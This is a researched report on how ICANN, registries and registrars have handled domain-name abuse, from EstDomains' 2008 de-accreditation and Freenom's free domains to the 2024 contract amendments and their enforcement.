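On 28 October 2008, ICANN sent Tsastsin notice that it would end EstDomains' contract, the Registrar Accreditation Agreement, on 12 November. It relied on section 5.3, which allowed it to do so if a court convicted an officer or director of a felony or a financial offence, "provided such officer or director is not removed in such circumstances" (ICANN, 2008).

Konstantin Poltev replied for EstDomains the next day. According to Softpedia (2008), he said he had been president since June and enclosed Tsastsin's resignation, dated 25 June. He also said Tsastsin had appealed to Estonia's Supreme Court, and that under Estonian law the appeal cancelled the verdict. ICANN suspended the termination the same day while it investigated.

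On 7 November ICANN lifted the stay and set a new termination date of 24 November. Its letter, *Notice of Termination (Termination Stay Lifted)* (2008), does not explain why it rejected Poltev's claims. The resignation was a weak defence in any case. Virus Bulletin's *ICANN pulls plug on registrar favoured by cyber crooks* (2008) says EstDomains claimed that Tsastsin had resigned before his conviction, but the court convicted him on 6 February and, even on EstDomains' account, he stayed in office for another 140 days. ICANN's records still listed him as the main contact in November because EstDomains had sent its notice of the change to ICANN's Brussels office instead of its California headquarters.

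The appeal was a more serious objection because a higher court might have overturned the verdict. ICANN said on 12 November that it had looked for independent information about the appeal, but it did not publish what it found.

The abusive domains prompted the legal case but played no part in it. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, had written about EstDomains and its president's past, and *Ding Dong The Witch Is Dead!* credits his articles with leading people in the ICANN community to look for the Estonian court records. Another blog post, Dynamoo's *estdomains is not dead yet* (2008), argued that the proper reason to close EstDomains was its long association with organised crime.

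What EstDomains knew about its customers would have been a better reason to remove it, but ICANN would have had to prove that knowledge, whereas the president's conviction was already on record. Relying on the conviction set little precedent, because ICANN could not have used the same clause against a registrar with the same customers and a president with no criminal record. ICANN's present contracts require registrars to act on abuse, so it no longer has to wait for a registrar's president to be convicted.

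### The names moved to Directi

When a registrar loses its accreditation, ICANN arranges for another to take over its customers. The outgoing registrar may nominate its successor, and EstDomains chose Directi. ICANN approved the choice and announced it on 25 November in *281,000 Domains to be Transferred from EstDomains to Directi* (2008). Directi had publicly cut ties with EstDomains only weeks earlier.

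The move was easy for the customers. They paid nothing, and they kept their control panels because both companies ran the same software. ResellerClub, the Directi business that took them on, told them that EstDomains had started as a ResellerClub reseller. The main inconvenience was that they could not buy new domain names from 21 November until the transfer was complete.

ICANN aimed to protect the owners of the names, with good reason. Experts cited by Virus Bulletin estimated that tens of thousands of malicious domains had used EstDomains. Even 90,000 would have been less than a third of the registrar's domains, so deleting them all would have removed at least two other domains for every malicious one.

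The transfer moved the malicious names to Directi, which had begun to suspend such domains. HostExploit published a list of 272,488 former EstDomains names that were active at Directi on 1 December, about 8,500 fewer than ICANN's estimate. Directi may have suspended some of the missing 3%, but others could have expired or moved to another registrar, and ICANN's figure was approximate.

Directi and HostExploit published totals for suspensions across all of Directi, which do not show how many of the names came from EstDomains. They do suggest an upper limit:

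| Published | Names that Directi suspended |
|---|---|
| October 2008 | 175,547 in total |
| December 2008 | 180,745 in total since August, or 5,198 more |
| April 2009 | 8,506 in its latest review |

Even if all 5,198 and 8,506 names had come from EstDomains, they would total 13,704, just under 5% of those transferred. The true number could be higher if Directi made other large suspensions between the last two reports, but these figures show no sign of a mass clean-up. The figure of 180,745 suspensions is sometimes quoted alongside the EstDomains transfer, but Directi had made nearly all of them before the names arrived.

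Directi's methods were more promising than its totals. When it received a complaint, it checked the customer's other domains, then the reseller's, then its whole database, according to HostExploit's *Actions against registry services abuse* (2009). It looked for repeated contact details, blacklisted name servers and series of similar names, such as 2008bases1.net and 2008bases2.net. Avalanche used invented owners for its domains, which would have defeated the check on contact details but not necessarily a search by customer account.

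In May 2011, ResellerClub passed 18,000 former EstDomains names to the Russian registrar Reg.ru so that their owners could get help in Russian (NIC.UA, *Reg.ru will service domains from Reseller Club*, 2011). These customers still had working names two and a half years after EstDomains closed.

Criminals already had alternatives to EstDomains. *Ding Dong The Witch Is Dead!* says that more criminals began using registrars based in China after Krebs's articles. The shift had probably started earlier, since Chinese registrars already managed most of the scam domains that Konte and colleagues found still active that May.

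### Rove Digital and DNSChanger

EstDomains was only part of Tsastsin's business. He was also chief executive and largest owner of Rove Digital, an Estonian company with revenue of several million euros a year, according to F-Secure, a Finnish security company. Through companies including Rove Digital, he and his partners spread DNSChanger, malware that changed the DNS settings on infected computers. Victims' lookups then went to resolvers the group controlled, so the group could send them to different sites from the ones they wanted. The group collected advertising fees for the traffic.

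Estonian police arrested Tsastsin and five other men on 8 November 2011. The group had infected about 4 million computers in 100 countries and made at least $14 million, according to eWeek's *FBI Busts Massive Click-Fraud Cyber-Ring That Netted $14 Million* (2011). One of the men arrested was Konstantin Poltev, according to EWDN's *Operation ‘Ghost Click’*. EstDomains had presented Poltev, its new president, to ICANN as evidence of a fresh start, but he was now accused of belonging to the same group as Tsastsin.

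Tsastsin pleaded guilty in 2015. In April 2016 a judge in New York sentenced him to 87 months in prison and fined him $2.5 million, as OCCRP's *US* (2016) reported. He had already served nearly five years, according to the Associated Press (2016).

The scheme ran from 2007 until October 2011, nearly three years after ICANN closed the registrar. Losing EstDomains may have deprived the group of income and a convenient supply of domain names, but the malware business didn't depend on it and continued until the arrests ended it.

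### What happened when .cn became expensive

Spammers' domain names kept working after EstDomains was removed, so the case can't show how much spammers suffer when a registrar or registry actually turns them away. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) examines two cases in which spammers did lose something.

The first change came from a registry, CNNIC, which for much of 2007 and 2008 had offered .cn names for one yuan (10 to 15 US cents) and asked for few documents. Spammers bought them in bulk to use briefly and discard. From 14 December 2009, CNNIC required paper documents, including company credentials and a stamped seal, and restricted registrations by individuals and through foreign registrars. The lowest reported price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10, so 1,000 names cost roughly $10,000 instead of $100 to $150.

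The researchers collected the domains advertised in three streams of spam and looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000. New .cn registrations almost stopped within days. Much of the drop came before CNNIC announced the rules on 11 December, so some spammers may have had advance warning. Spammers moved to Russia's .ru, the next cheapest option, and by mid-January they were registering as many names there as they had under .cn.

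Spammers' existing .cn names continued to work, and the spammers kept advertising them for about six weeks, then switched to .ru within a single week in late January. They had apparently used up a stock of cheap names before paying for others, and the total volume of spam did not change.

For China the policy was still a success. Spamhaus reported that many foreign networks had begun to block email containing .cn links. This must have harmed honest owners of .cn names. The rules removed the cause of that problem, but they made registration slower and more expensive for honest customers. Liu and colleagues concluded that a higher minimum price would hinder spammers only if it applied worldwide.

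### What happened when eNom suspended pharmacies

eNom, an American registrar with just over 8% of the world market, had a reputation for ignoring complaints about illegal online pharmacies. In September 2010 it agreed to let LegitScript, one of its main critics, identify them. Liu and colleagues had found 1,223 .com domains at eNom that spam had recently advertised and that led to online pharmacies. By the end of January 2011 these were in the following state:

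| What happened to the domain | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| eNom suspended it | 825 | 67% |
| It was still active | 190 | 16% |
| It moved to another registrar | 151 | 12% |
| It had disappeared from .com for other reasons | 57 | 5% |

Suspension hurt the spammers more than the .cn rules had, because they lost names they had already paid for and advertised. Of the 151 names that escaped suspension, 100 went to a registrar called Realtime within three days in October. All 100 belonged to one pharmacy scheme, RX-Promotion, whose operators had probably expected the suspensions. The researchers suspected that spammers transferred only their more valuable names, such as those that ranked well in search engines, and abandoned the rest.

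The 67% overstates what the agreement achieved. Among the 13,063 pharmacy domains at other registrars, 47% also disappeared from .com before they were due to expire. The comparable figure for eNom, including both suspensions and other disappearances, is 72%. The agreement may therefore account for about 25 percentage points of that, if eNom's pharmacies were otherwise similar to the rest.

Many of the suspensions also came too late. eNom made most of them on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers finished collecting the spam. An earlier study of the Storm botnet, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that spammers used a domain for less than six days on average. A spammer who expects to discard a name within a week loses little if the registrar suspends it two months later.

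The agreement covered only one registrar and one kind of crime. eNom had 9% of the 14,286 pharmacy domains in the study, so the 825 suspensions removed fewer than 6% of them. LegitScript was not looking for sites selling fake antivirus software or replica watches, so those sites could stay at eNom.

### Is abuse concentrated in a few registrars?

If most abusive names are registered with a handful of registrars, pressuring those registrars looks like an efficient policy. KnujOn (2009) reported that ten registrars held 83% of the domains advertised in spam since June 2008. Ten would be about 1% of the roughly 1,000 registrars accredited at the time of Liu and colleagues' study.

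Counts like this make large registrars look worse than small ones, since a company with millions of customers will have more criminals among them than one with a few thousand. LegitScript and KnujOn had found far more counterfeit pharmacies at eNom than at any other registrar, but its 9% share of the pharmacy domains in the 2011 study was close to its share of the whole market. eNom was still at fault for responding slowly to complaints. KnujOn itself cautioned that its figures pointed to problems at certain registrars and "not necessarily malfeasance". More recent rankings can mislead in other ways, as the Registrar of Last Resort's first place in the 2024 malware count shows.

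A better comparison uses the share of each registrar's names that are abusive and how long those names stay active after a complaint. Suppose one registrar has 9,000 abusive names among 10 million and suspends them within a day, while another has 2,000 among 50,000 and leaves them active for a month. The larger registrar has more than four times as many abusive names, but the smaller one's rate is 4%, compared with 0.09%, and its abusive names stay active 30 times as long.

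Even an accurate ranking goes out of date quickly. KnujOn said much had changed in the nine months since it published its first list. Spammers had moved from .cn to .ru in about a month, and RX-Promotion moved 100 names in three days. By comparison, ICANN took 27 days to close EstDomains after sending its first notice.

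## What did Freenom's free domains and their end show?

When .cn names became expensive in 2009, spammers found others within weeks. Until January 2023, criminals could get free names from Freenom, a Dutch company, under five country-code domains: .tk (Tokelau), .ml (Mali), .ga (Gabon), .cf (Central African Republic) and .gq (Equatorial Guinea). After Freenom stopped giving names away, phishing on those domains almost disappeared, but phishing worldwide fell only briefly.

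### How a free name earned money

Freenom ran the domains under contracts with the countries' governments, according to *Phishing Landscape 2023* by Interisle, a consulting firm that publishes yearly counts of phishing. When a free name expired, or Freenom suspended it for abuse, the company took it back and showed advertising to anyone who still visited. Freenom never deleted names, according to cctld.ru, the website of the body that coordinates Russia's .ru. As a result, they piled up, and .tk once had more than 40 million, according to Domain Incite's *Freenom is back, but no longer free*.

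Freenom could therefore profit from a phishing site even after closing it, because the phisher's links kept bringing in visitors. EstDomains, by contrast, ignored complaints. Freenom claimed that it had given Meta, the owner of Facebook, a tool for switching off abusive names, and that Meta had never used it. Even if that is true, suspension is a weak deterrent when the next name is free. If names cost $10 each and defenders suspend 99 of a phisher's 100 names before anyone visits them, the surviving name has in effect cost him $1,000. Freenom charged him nothing, so there was also no payment for a bank to refuse or for police to trace.

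ICANN had little power over the free names, because its contracts don't cover country-code domains. It had a contract with Freenom's registrar arm, OpenTLD, which sold names in domains such as .com but had only 14,546 of them in September 2023. ICANN disciplined OpenTLD repeatedly from 2015 onwards. Domain Incite's accounts of these cases mention missing paperwork, customers who lost expired names, and names that OpenTLD had registered in imitation of rival registrars, but none of the cases was about phishing on the free domains.

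### How much phishing used these domains?

Interisle takes its data from four lists of reported phishing sites, including the Anti-Phishing Working Group's. It counts a site that imitates a particular brand as one "phishing attack", and each domain name reported for phishing as one "phishing domain", however many attacks it hosts. Interisle calls a domain "maliciously registered" if a phisher appears to have obtained it to use for phishing instead of breaking into somebody else's site. It assumes this whenever the phishing starts within 14 days of the domain's first appearance.

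By 2013, about 28% of the world's malicious registrations were under Freenom's top-level domains. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Freenom's five top-level domains accounted for 8% of all registered names and 14% of phishing domains. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found that all five were among the ten top-level domains that phishers abused most.

Interisle also states that 223,000 Freenom names made up 14% of phishing domains in its previous study. That can't be right, since 223,000 is 26% of the study's total of 853,987. The 14% for 2022–23 is easier to believe. Domains under country codes were 39% of all phishing domains that year, and Freenom had 40% of those, or about 16% of the total.

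The 8% probably makes Freenom look safer than it was, because the total behind it seems to include millions of names the company was holding for advertising. Using smaller totals for individual top-level domains, Interisle found 471 phishing domains for every 10,000 names in .ml, compared with 21 in .com.

### From the lawsuit to the mass removal

Meta sued Freenom in December 2022 and asked the US court to seal the case. The court refused, and Meta filed an amended complaint around the start of March 2023, as Krebs on Security (2023) reported. Meta accused Freenom of cybersquatting (registering names that imitate a trademark), citing names such as faceb00k.ga. It claimed $100,000 for each of 5,000 names, or $500 million.

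One of Freenom's investors had also asked a court in Amsterdam, in the company's home country, to investigate it. In October 2022, the court found that Freenom had repeatedly broken reporting rules, and appointed a supervisory director to its board. The court published the decision in late December.

In January 2023 Freenom stopped accepting registrations and blamed technical problems. Interisle and Domain Incite both date the pause to the start of the year, but the web-survey company Netcraft puts it in March, in a text reproduced in *Cloudflare loses 22% of its domains in Freenom .tk shutdown* (2024). Interisle thinks the two court cases prompted the pause. Both cases reached a critical point within weeks of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

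The governments acted next. Gabon took back .ga on 7 June 2023, and Mali recovered .ml on 17 July, when Freenom's contract expired.

ICANN then sent OpenTLD three breach notices in four weeks. In the first, *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023), dated 20 September, ICANN said that the company had withheld records and prevented customers from renewing expired names. ICANN sent the second on 29 September and the third on 17 October. The third concerned a name belonging to the organisers of the Paris Olympics, which OpenTLD would not unlock for transfer. ICANN ended the accreditation on 25 November (Murphy, 2023, *ICANN cans Freenom*).

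On 12 February 2024 Freenom announced that it had settled with Meta for an undisclosed sum and had "independently decided to exit the domain name business". By the following month, at least 12.6 million .tk, .cf and .gq names had stopped working. That was 98.7% of the Freenom names that were still resolving a month earlier, according to *Freenom shuts down 12.6 million domains* (Murphy, 2024).

### Which step stopped the phishing?

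The halt to new registrations seems to have caused nearly all of the fall in abuse of Freenom's domains. In November 2022, they accounted for more than 60% of the phishing domains reported under country codes. By the end of April 2023, before any government had taken its domain back, their share was less than 15%. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), which uses a different dataset, counted 10,931 maliciously registered Freenom domains in 2022 and 52 in 2024, a fall of 99.5%.

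Dave Piscitello of Interisle warned in Krebs on Security (2023) that some blocklists remove a name after 14 days, some after 30, and others never. These differences make the exact month of the fall uncertain, but they could not produce a fall of 99.5%.

EstDomains' customers had kept their names and could buy more from other registrars. Freenom's customers also kept their names at first, but could not get new free ones. Phishers constantly need new names because browsers and email filters soon block the old ones. Stopping the supply was therefore enough to end most phishing on Freenom's names, and very little remained by the time Freenom removed 12.6 million of them in 2024.

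Trademark law had reached domains that ICANN's contracts did not cover. Meta had already used it against the registrar Namecheap, and the two companies settled in April 2022. New phishing domains at Namecheap fell by more than half in the following quarter. Newfold, another registrar group, settled a similar suit in September 2026. Murphy (2026), in *Newfold settles Meta cybersquatting lawsuit*, reports that Newfold gave Meta a fast track for taking down names.

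Some people in the domain industry dislike this approach. McCormac (2023), in *Phishing domains tanked in ccTLDs after Meta sued Freenom*, feared that other brand owners would sue registries instead of using the normal dispute procedures for individual names. The worry is reasonable, since a registry facing a claim for $500 million may give in even if it has done nothing wrong. No court tested Meta's claims against Freenom. But the normal procedures deal with names that somebody has already registered, so they could not have stopped Freenom from giving out new ones.

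### Did phishing fall overall?

Phishing fell for a few months after Freenom's free domains ended. Interisle counted 426,364 phishing domains from November 2022 to January 2023 and 208,031 in the next three months, a drop of 51%. Phishing attacks fell by 32%.

Freenom can't account for the whole drop of 218,333. Its 14% share for the whole year comes to about 157,000 domains. Even if all of them had been in use in the first of those quarters and none in the second, they would explain only 72% of the drop. Phishers had also registered an unusually large number of .us names in January 2023 and then moved away from .us.

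The yearly totals hardly show Freenom's disappearance:

| May to April | Phishing attacks | Phishing domains | Attacks using subdomain services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 1,122,579 | 853,987 | 143,506 |
| 2022–23 | 1,850,392 | 1,124,679 | 302,086 |
| 2023–24 | 1,897,952 | 1,117,670 | 454,948 |
| 2024–25 | 1,963,390 | 1,542,922 | 256,026 |
| 2025–26 | 4,251,720 | 3,103,438 | 432,990 |

The last row comes from *Phishing Activity* (2026) on the Cybercrime Information Center, the website where Interisle publishes its data. The site lists 1,129,248 phishing domains for May to July 2026, slightly more than the total for all of 2022–23.

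Some of the latest increase may come from better reporting, because Interisle collected 87% more reports in 2025–26. But attacks rose by 117%, and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG, 2026) also recorded an increase, from 853,244 attacks in the last quarter of 2025 to 971,181 in the first quarter of 2026.

Other measurements disagree about the trend. APWG (2026) recorded 425,808 attacks in June 2026, its highest monthly total since April 2023. April 2023 must therefore have had at least about as many, although Freenom had stopped three months earlier. Interisle found only 382,422 attacks in February, March and April 2023 together. It uses APWG's reports but merges reports about the same site, which may explain part of the gap.

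The security company Zscaler saw phishing fall by about 20% in both 2024 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns*. But Zscaler counts individual hits (more than 2 billion in 2023), so its total can fall while the number of phishing sites rises, if each site attracts fewer victims.

### Where did the phishers go?

Most of the evidence points to the new gTLDs, the more than 1,000 endings such as .top and .xyz that ICANN has added since about 2013. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) reports that their share of phishing domains rose from 25% in 2022–23 to 42% the next year. That is an increase of roughly 188,000 domains, somewhat more than the about 157,000 that Freenom had supplied.

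The match is suggestive, but Interisle counts domain names and does not track who registers them. It attributes only part of the increase to phishers leaving Freenom. The new gTLDs' share had been rising before Freenom stopped, and the number of phishing domains in .top had more than tripled between the 2021 and 2023 studies.

Later growth has even less to do with Freenom. By 2024–25 the new gTLDs accounted for 51% of phishing domains. One of them, .xin, went from nine phishing domains to 42,724 in a year, mostly because of a text-message scam demanding unpaid road tolls (Interisle, *Phishing Landscape 2025*, 2025). Chinese companies that sell phishing kits and services ran the scam, and nothing suggests that they were former Freenom customers looking for a replacement.

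Other country codes did not take Freenom's place, at least at first. Country-code domains made up 39% of phishing domains in 2022–23, 15% the next year and 11% the year after. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* reports that phishers used .cn more when Freenom's free names ended, but in Interisle's data .cn phishing domains fell from 117,785 in 2022–23 to 55,627 in 2023–24. The two studies use different data, but the big rise in .cn came before the free names ended, from about 16,000 in the 2021 study to more than 100,000 in 2022. The count rose again to 167,651 in 2025–26, too late for Freenom to be the obvious cause.

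Subdomain services look like the closest substitute for Freenom's free domains. Companies such as Google and Cloudflare let people build a site at an address like name.blogspot.com, usually for free. Attacks using these services rose by 51% in the year after Freenom stopped, but they had already risen by 111% the year before. Google's services account for all of the later increase, since attacks there grew by about 170,000 while the total for all providers grew by about 153,000. At least 44,000 of the attacks using Google's services came from one campaign against customers of Gazprom, the Russian gas company.

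The total then dropped sharply because Google reduced abuse of its blogging service, according to Domain Name Wire's *Report names commonly used TLDs for phishing attacks* (2025). But phishers turned to other providers in this case too, and the total rose again in 2025–26, according to Strutt and Piscitello's *Phishing Landscape 2026* (2026).

### What lawful users lost

Freenom's honest customers suffered more from the later steps than from the halt in new registrations. When Gabon took over .ga, it announced that millions of names would disappear because Freenom had not handed over their data. Without that data, the new operator could not have known whom to contact. Many of the seven million names in .ga probably belonged to Freenom itself, but anyone running a real site on one of the others lost its address.

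In February 2024, people on social media reported that Freenom was renewing free names for nine years. Weeks later nearly all the names in .tk, .cf and .gq were gone. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for websites, lost 22% of its domains in Netcraft's survey. This suggests that many of the names were in use, some surely by criminals, but nobody seems to have counted how many of the 12.6 million names had honest users.

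Customers who had bought .com and similar names from OpenTLD were better protected. After one told Domain Name Wire that they could no longer renew a domain, ICANN replied that it works with registries in such cases to keep names from being deleted. ICANN (2023) looked for another registrar to take about 13,555 names, and the French company Gandi received them in early 2024. No such procedure covered the free names, so the far larger number of customers who had those could lose them.

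### The five domains since

Mali now runs .ml itself, and Afnic, the French registry, runs .ga for Gabon. Netcraft noticed a sharp fall in cybercrime on both domains after Freenom paused registrations but before the new operators took over, so the change of operator can't have caused it.

About two and a half years after Meta's lawsuit, Domain Incite found Freenom back in business, selling .tk, .cf and .gq names from €8.22 a year. Reports that the Central African Republic and Equatorial Guinea had ended their contracts were apparently wrong. Freenom had promised in the settlement to treat Meta as a trusted source of complaints and to block certain names in advance, but facebooklogin.tk appeared to be available.

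### Was it the price?

Freenom's disappearance in 2023 is limited evidence about the effect of price, because nobody could register a new name there at any price. It shows what happens when a large free supply ends. The relaunch is a better test of price. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity in Top-level Domains (TLDs)* (2026) lists none of the five among the 20 top-level domains with the most phishing domains. The twentieth had 35,077, whereas .ml alone had 76,715 in 2022–23. But three of the five restarted with almost no names, and a small top-level domain can have few phishing domains even if its rate is high. The centre's ranking by rate leaves out top-level domains with fewer than 30,000 names.

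Research on other domains also links low prices to abuse. *INFERMAL* (2025), which examined how phishers choose registrars and top-level domains, associates each dollar of discount with 49% more malicious registrations. Free extras such as web hosting were associated with 88% more, and strict registration rules with 63% fewer.

Interisle found that 24 of the 25 new gTLDs with the highest phishing rates sold names for less than $6, and 18 for less than $2. This doesn't show that cheap domains are usually abused, because Interisle chose those 25 for their high rates. Its 2024 study found seven country-code domains that cost less than $6 and had very little phishing. Interisle thinks their registration rules or how their operators ran them helped keep phishers away. Freenom charged nothing and had no effective checks, so its record can't show how much either charging or checks alone would have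 reduced abuse.

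## What must registrars and registries do about abuse?

In 2008 ICANN had to rely on a criminal conviction to remove EstDomains, because its contracts set no rule for dealing with malicious names. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and gTLD registries to stop or disrupt certain kinds of abuse. On 27 August 2026 ICANN closed Trustname, a "bulletproof" registrar, after trying for months to make it act on phishing reports, according to NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). The contractual requirement took effect 16 years after ICANN's security committee asked for action on fast flux, and it still has large gaps.

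### Why the fast-flux working group made no rule

When ICANN's SSAC published its advisory in January 2008, some registrars already had measures that made double flux harder. The committee encouraged ICANN, registries and registrars to adopt these as best practices and to consider adding them to future contracts. It also listed ideas for further study, including a limit on how often a customer could change name servers.

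Policy for gTLDs comes from the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN where registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial users negotiate. If its council and ICANN's board approve a "consensus policy", every accredited registrar and gTLD registry must follow it. Mike Rodenbaugh, a council member, forwarded the ICANN SSAC advisory to his colleagues and wrote that fast flux "appears to have no legitimate purpose".

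ICANN's staff recommended more research before any policy work, but the council opened a formal process in May 2008. *Final Report on Fast Flux Hosting* (Konings, 2009) lists the questions the council gave the working group. They included who benefits from fast flux and whom it harms, whether registrars take part in it, what measures could reduce the harm, and what burden those measures would place on legitimate services.

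The council had defined fast flux as rapid and repeated changes to a domain's address or name-server records. The group found many lawful services that fit this definition. Busy websites change addresses to spread their load or survive an outage. Some companies give a fixed name to home computers whose addresses change. A name server on a ship or aircraft needs a short TTL because it moves from one network to another. Some providers change addresses to help people get around government blocking.

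The group eventually called the lawful practice "volatile networking" and the criminal kind a "fast flux attack network". The main difference was that an attack network runs at least partly on computers whose owners have not agreed to it. The distinction is sensible but hard to turn into a rule for registrars, because a DNS record doesn't show whether a machine's owner has consented.

K Claffy, an internet researcher, told the group that the difficulty "only holds on paper". She thought criminal networks differed from lawful ones in many measurable ways, and that a list of exempt domains could correct mistakes. The Mannheim score's accuracy in tests supports her view. But if registrars had applied it automatically to 100 million domains, its 0.02% error rate would have produced 20,000 mistakes, so a person would still have had to check the results.

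The group considered minimum TTLs, a fee for changing name servers, and a requirement that several contacts confirm each change, but endorsed none of them. Gary Warner of the University of Alabama pointed out that a fee would not deter people who pay with stolen credit cards. No one could enforce a minimum TTL on records that a domain's owner publishes from their own name servers.

Members also disagreed about whether ICANN could make such a rule, because fast flux concerns how people use domain names, not how they register them. The registries added that a rule would cover only gTLDs, while almost half the world's domain names were under country codes. Registrars preferred voluntary practices and expected a new policy to have little effect on fraud. Non-commercial users worried about people who needed these techniques to speak anonymously. Warner replied that he had seen no evidence of advocacy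 groups using fast flux, and that the report's only example was a site encouraging people to break local law.

According to ICANN's announcement, the final report in August 2009 offered six ideas and no new policy. The council could sort the possible remedies into policy, best practice and industry solutions, or see whether general rules on registration abuse would cover fast flux. ICANN could set up a public system for reporting fast-flux domains and promote good practice among registrars. The other two ideas were to involve more organisations and to redefine the question. Security experts had wanted more. For example, in iTnews' *ICANN recommendations on fast-flux hosting not tough enough*, Randy Abrams of the antivirus company ESET asked for stricter guidelines on how, and how quickly, registrars respond to complaints.

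Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, made the most useful criticism, which was that the group had spent too much time on technical symptoms. He wrote that fast flux is distinctive because defenders can't stop the hosting, so they have to stop the name from resolving. He concluded that ICANN should work out when a registrar ought to suspend a name, whatever technique its owner uses, and how to compensate innocent owners. The present contracts partly follow this approach, since they list the kinds of abuse that require action and don't include fast flux.

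### The 2013 duty to investigate

In 2013, ICANN's standard contract with registrars, the Registrar Accreditation Agreement, added a general duty to deal with abuse. Registrars had to publish an address for complaints, investigate them promptly and respond appropriately. They also had to give the police in their own country a contact available day and night, and someone with the power to act had to review well-founded police reports within 24 hours.

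Critics called the general duty empty because the contract defined neither "abuse" nor an "appropriate" response. A registrar could forward a complaint to its customer, accept the customer's denial and close the case. ICANN could act against a registrar that didn't read abuse complaints, but had little basis to punish one that read them and did nothing.

But the duty had the advantage of covering every kind of abuse, and ICANN still enforces it. At a meeting transcribed in ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026), Leticia Castillo, who leads enforcement of the abuse rules, described a breach notice from January 2026. The registrar had failed to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domains allegedly linked to investment and cryptocurrency fraud.

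### What the 2024 amendments require

Under the amended contract, a registrar deals with a suspicious name as follows:

1. It receives a report or finds the problem itself.
2. It decides whether the activity is "DNS abuse", which means malware, botnets, phishing, pharming, or spam that delivers any of these four. Pharming redirects people to a false site without their knowledge, as DNSChanger did.
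3. It checks whether it has "actionable evidence", meaning enough readily available information to reach a reasonable conclusion about the name. An accusation with nothing to support it does not count.
4. If it has the evidence, it must promptly do what is reasonably necessary to stop the abuse or otherwise disrupt it.

The option to disrupt is useful mainly for hacked websites, where suspension would hurt an honest owner. The registrar can instead ask the owner or the hosting company to remove the phishing page. Under the contract, registrars are to consider how serious the harm is and what damage their action could do to others.

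Registries for gTLDs have a parallel duty. When a registry reasonably concludes from actionable evidence that somebody is using a name for DNS abuse, it must at least refer the name and the evidence to the registrar or act directly. After a referral, the registrar must act on the evidence, so referral works well unless the registrar is the problem.

### What the amendments leave out

There is no deadline. "Promptly" means within a reasonable time and without unreasonable delay, according to ICANN's guidance, which GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) repeats. Any single deadline would be too long for some cases and too short for others, which is the argument against setting one, but a contract could set a maximum and still require faster action in urgent cases. Spammers often discard a domain within days, so a registrar that takes a week can be too late even if it has good reasons.

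ICANN encourages registrars to monitor the names they sell for abuse, but they don't have to. Their duty to act begins only once they have evidence. When a registrar finds one malicious name, it doesn't have to check the customer's other names.

The definition excludes most disputes about website content. It would not cover an unlicensed pharmacy or a shop selling replica watches, even if the site advertised through spam, because spam counts only when it delivers one of the other four kinds of abuse. Many of the scam domains in the studies from 2008 to 2011 would have fallen outside the present rule. Investment fraud can also fall outside it, so the broader duty from 2013 still matters.

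The amendments don't reach country-code domains either, so ICANN could do no more about Freenom's free names today.

### What ICANN has enforced

ICANN began to enforce the new duties on the day they took effect. It has published these totals, each counted from 5 April 2024:

| Period | Investigations opened | Breach notices for DNS abuse | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | Not given | Not given | 2,528 suspended |
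| First six months | 192 | 2 | More than 2,700 suspended |
| To 5 December 2025 | 463 | 4 | Not given |
| About two years | Nearly 530 | Not given | More than 25,000 "mitigated" |

The first two rows come from ICANN (2024) and ICANN's *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025), and the third comes from Castillo. The last row comes from *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary of ICANN's account by the registrar NiceNIC.

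More than 90% of the suspensions in the first six months came in the first two months. A few cases involving many domains can evidently make up most of the total, so the later rise to 25,000 does not prove that ICANN became ten times as effective. ICANN averaged 32 new investigations a month in the first six months and about 19 a month in the following 14. The drop could mean that enforcement weakened or that registrars had started to comply.

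NiceNIC adds that more than 480 of the investigations had ended. About 66% led a registrar or registry to stop the abuse, and another 8% led to steps that disrupted it, often on compromised domains. About a quarter had neither result. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Twelve-Month Trends on DNS Abuse Reporting* says that a case also counts as resolved if the registrar did not have actionable evidence, so a resolved case may not have involved any action against a malicious name.

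The 25,000 domains that ICANN's investigations dealt with directly are equal to about 0.5% of the phishing domains Interisle counted between May 2024 and April 2026, which numbered about 4.6 million. Some of those were under country codes, which ICANN can't act on, but the share would still be small without them.

Registrars handle most complaints without ICANN. NiceNIC (2026) reported 28,176 complaints about 10,314 domains in April 2026, and said it had suspended 8,160 of them, or 79.1%. That is almost a third of ICANN's two-year total. Nobody seems to have checked NiceNIC's figures. If they are right, it received more than 900 complaints a day, which helps to explain why registrars resist rules that would require a long investigation of each one. It also received nearly three complaints per domain, so some could be duplicates that better reporting tools would remove.

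ICANN's enforcement matters mainly because it affects registrars that would otherwise do nothing. Its final sanction is to withdraw a registrar's accreditation, which it does mostly for failings unrelated to abuse. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) states that it sent termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026, primarily over unpaid fees. Unpaid fees are much easier to prove than inadequate responses to phishing. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that the registrar IPIP, like Trustname, lost its accreditation, but IPIP's failures concerned fees and registration data.

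Trustname is important because ICANN could act on the registrar's handling of abuse without a conviction. But the process took months, and customers could keep using malicious names in the meantime. The names may also outlast the registrar, as most of EstDomains' names did, although any accredited registrar that takes them over now has the same duty to act.

The special contact for the police has played almost no part in enforcement. ICANN (2026) shows no notices to registrars under that clause between June 2025 and May 2026. Registrars may be answering the police well, or the police may not be complaining to ICANN when registrars fail to answer them well.

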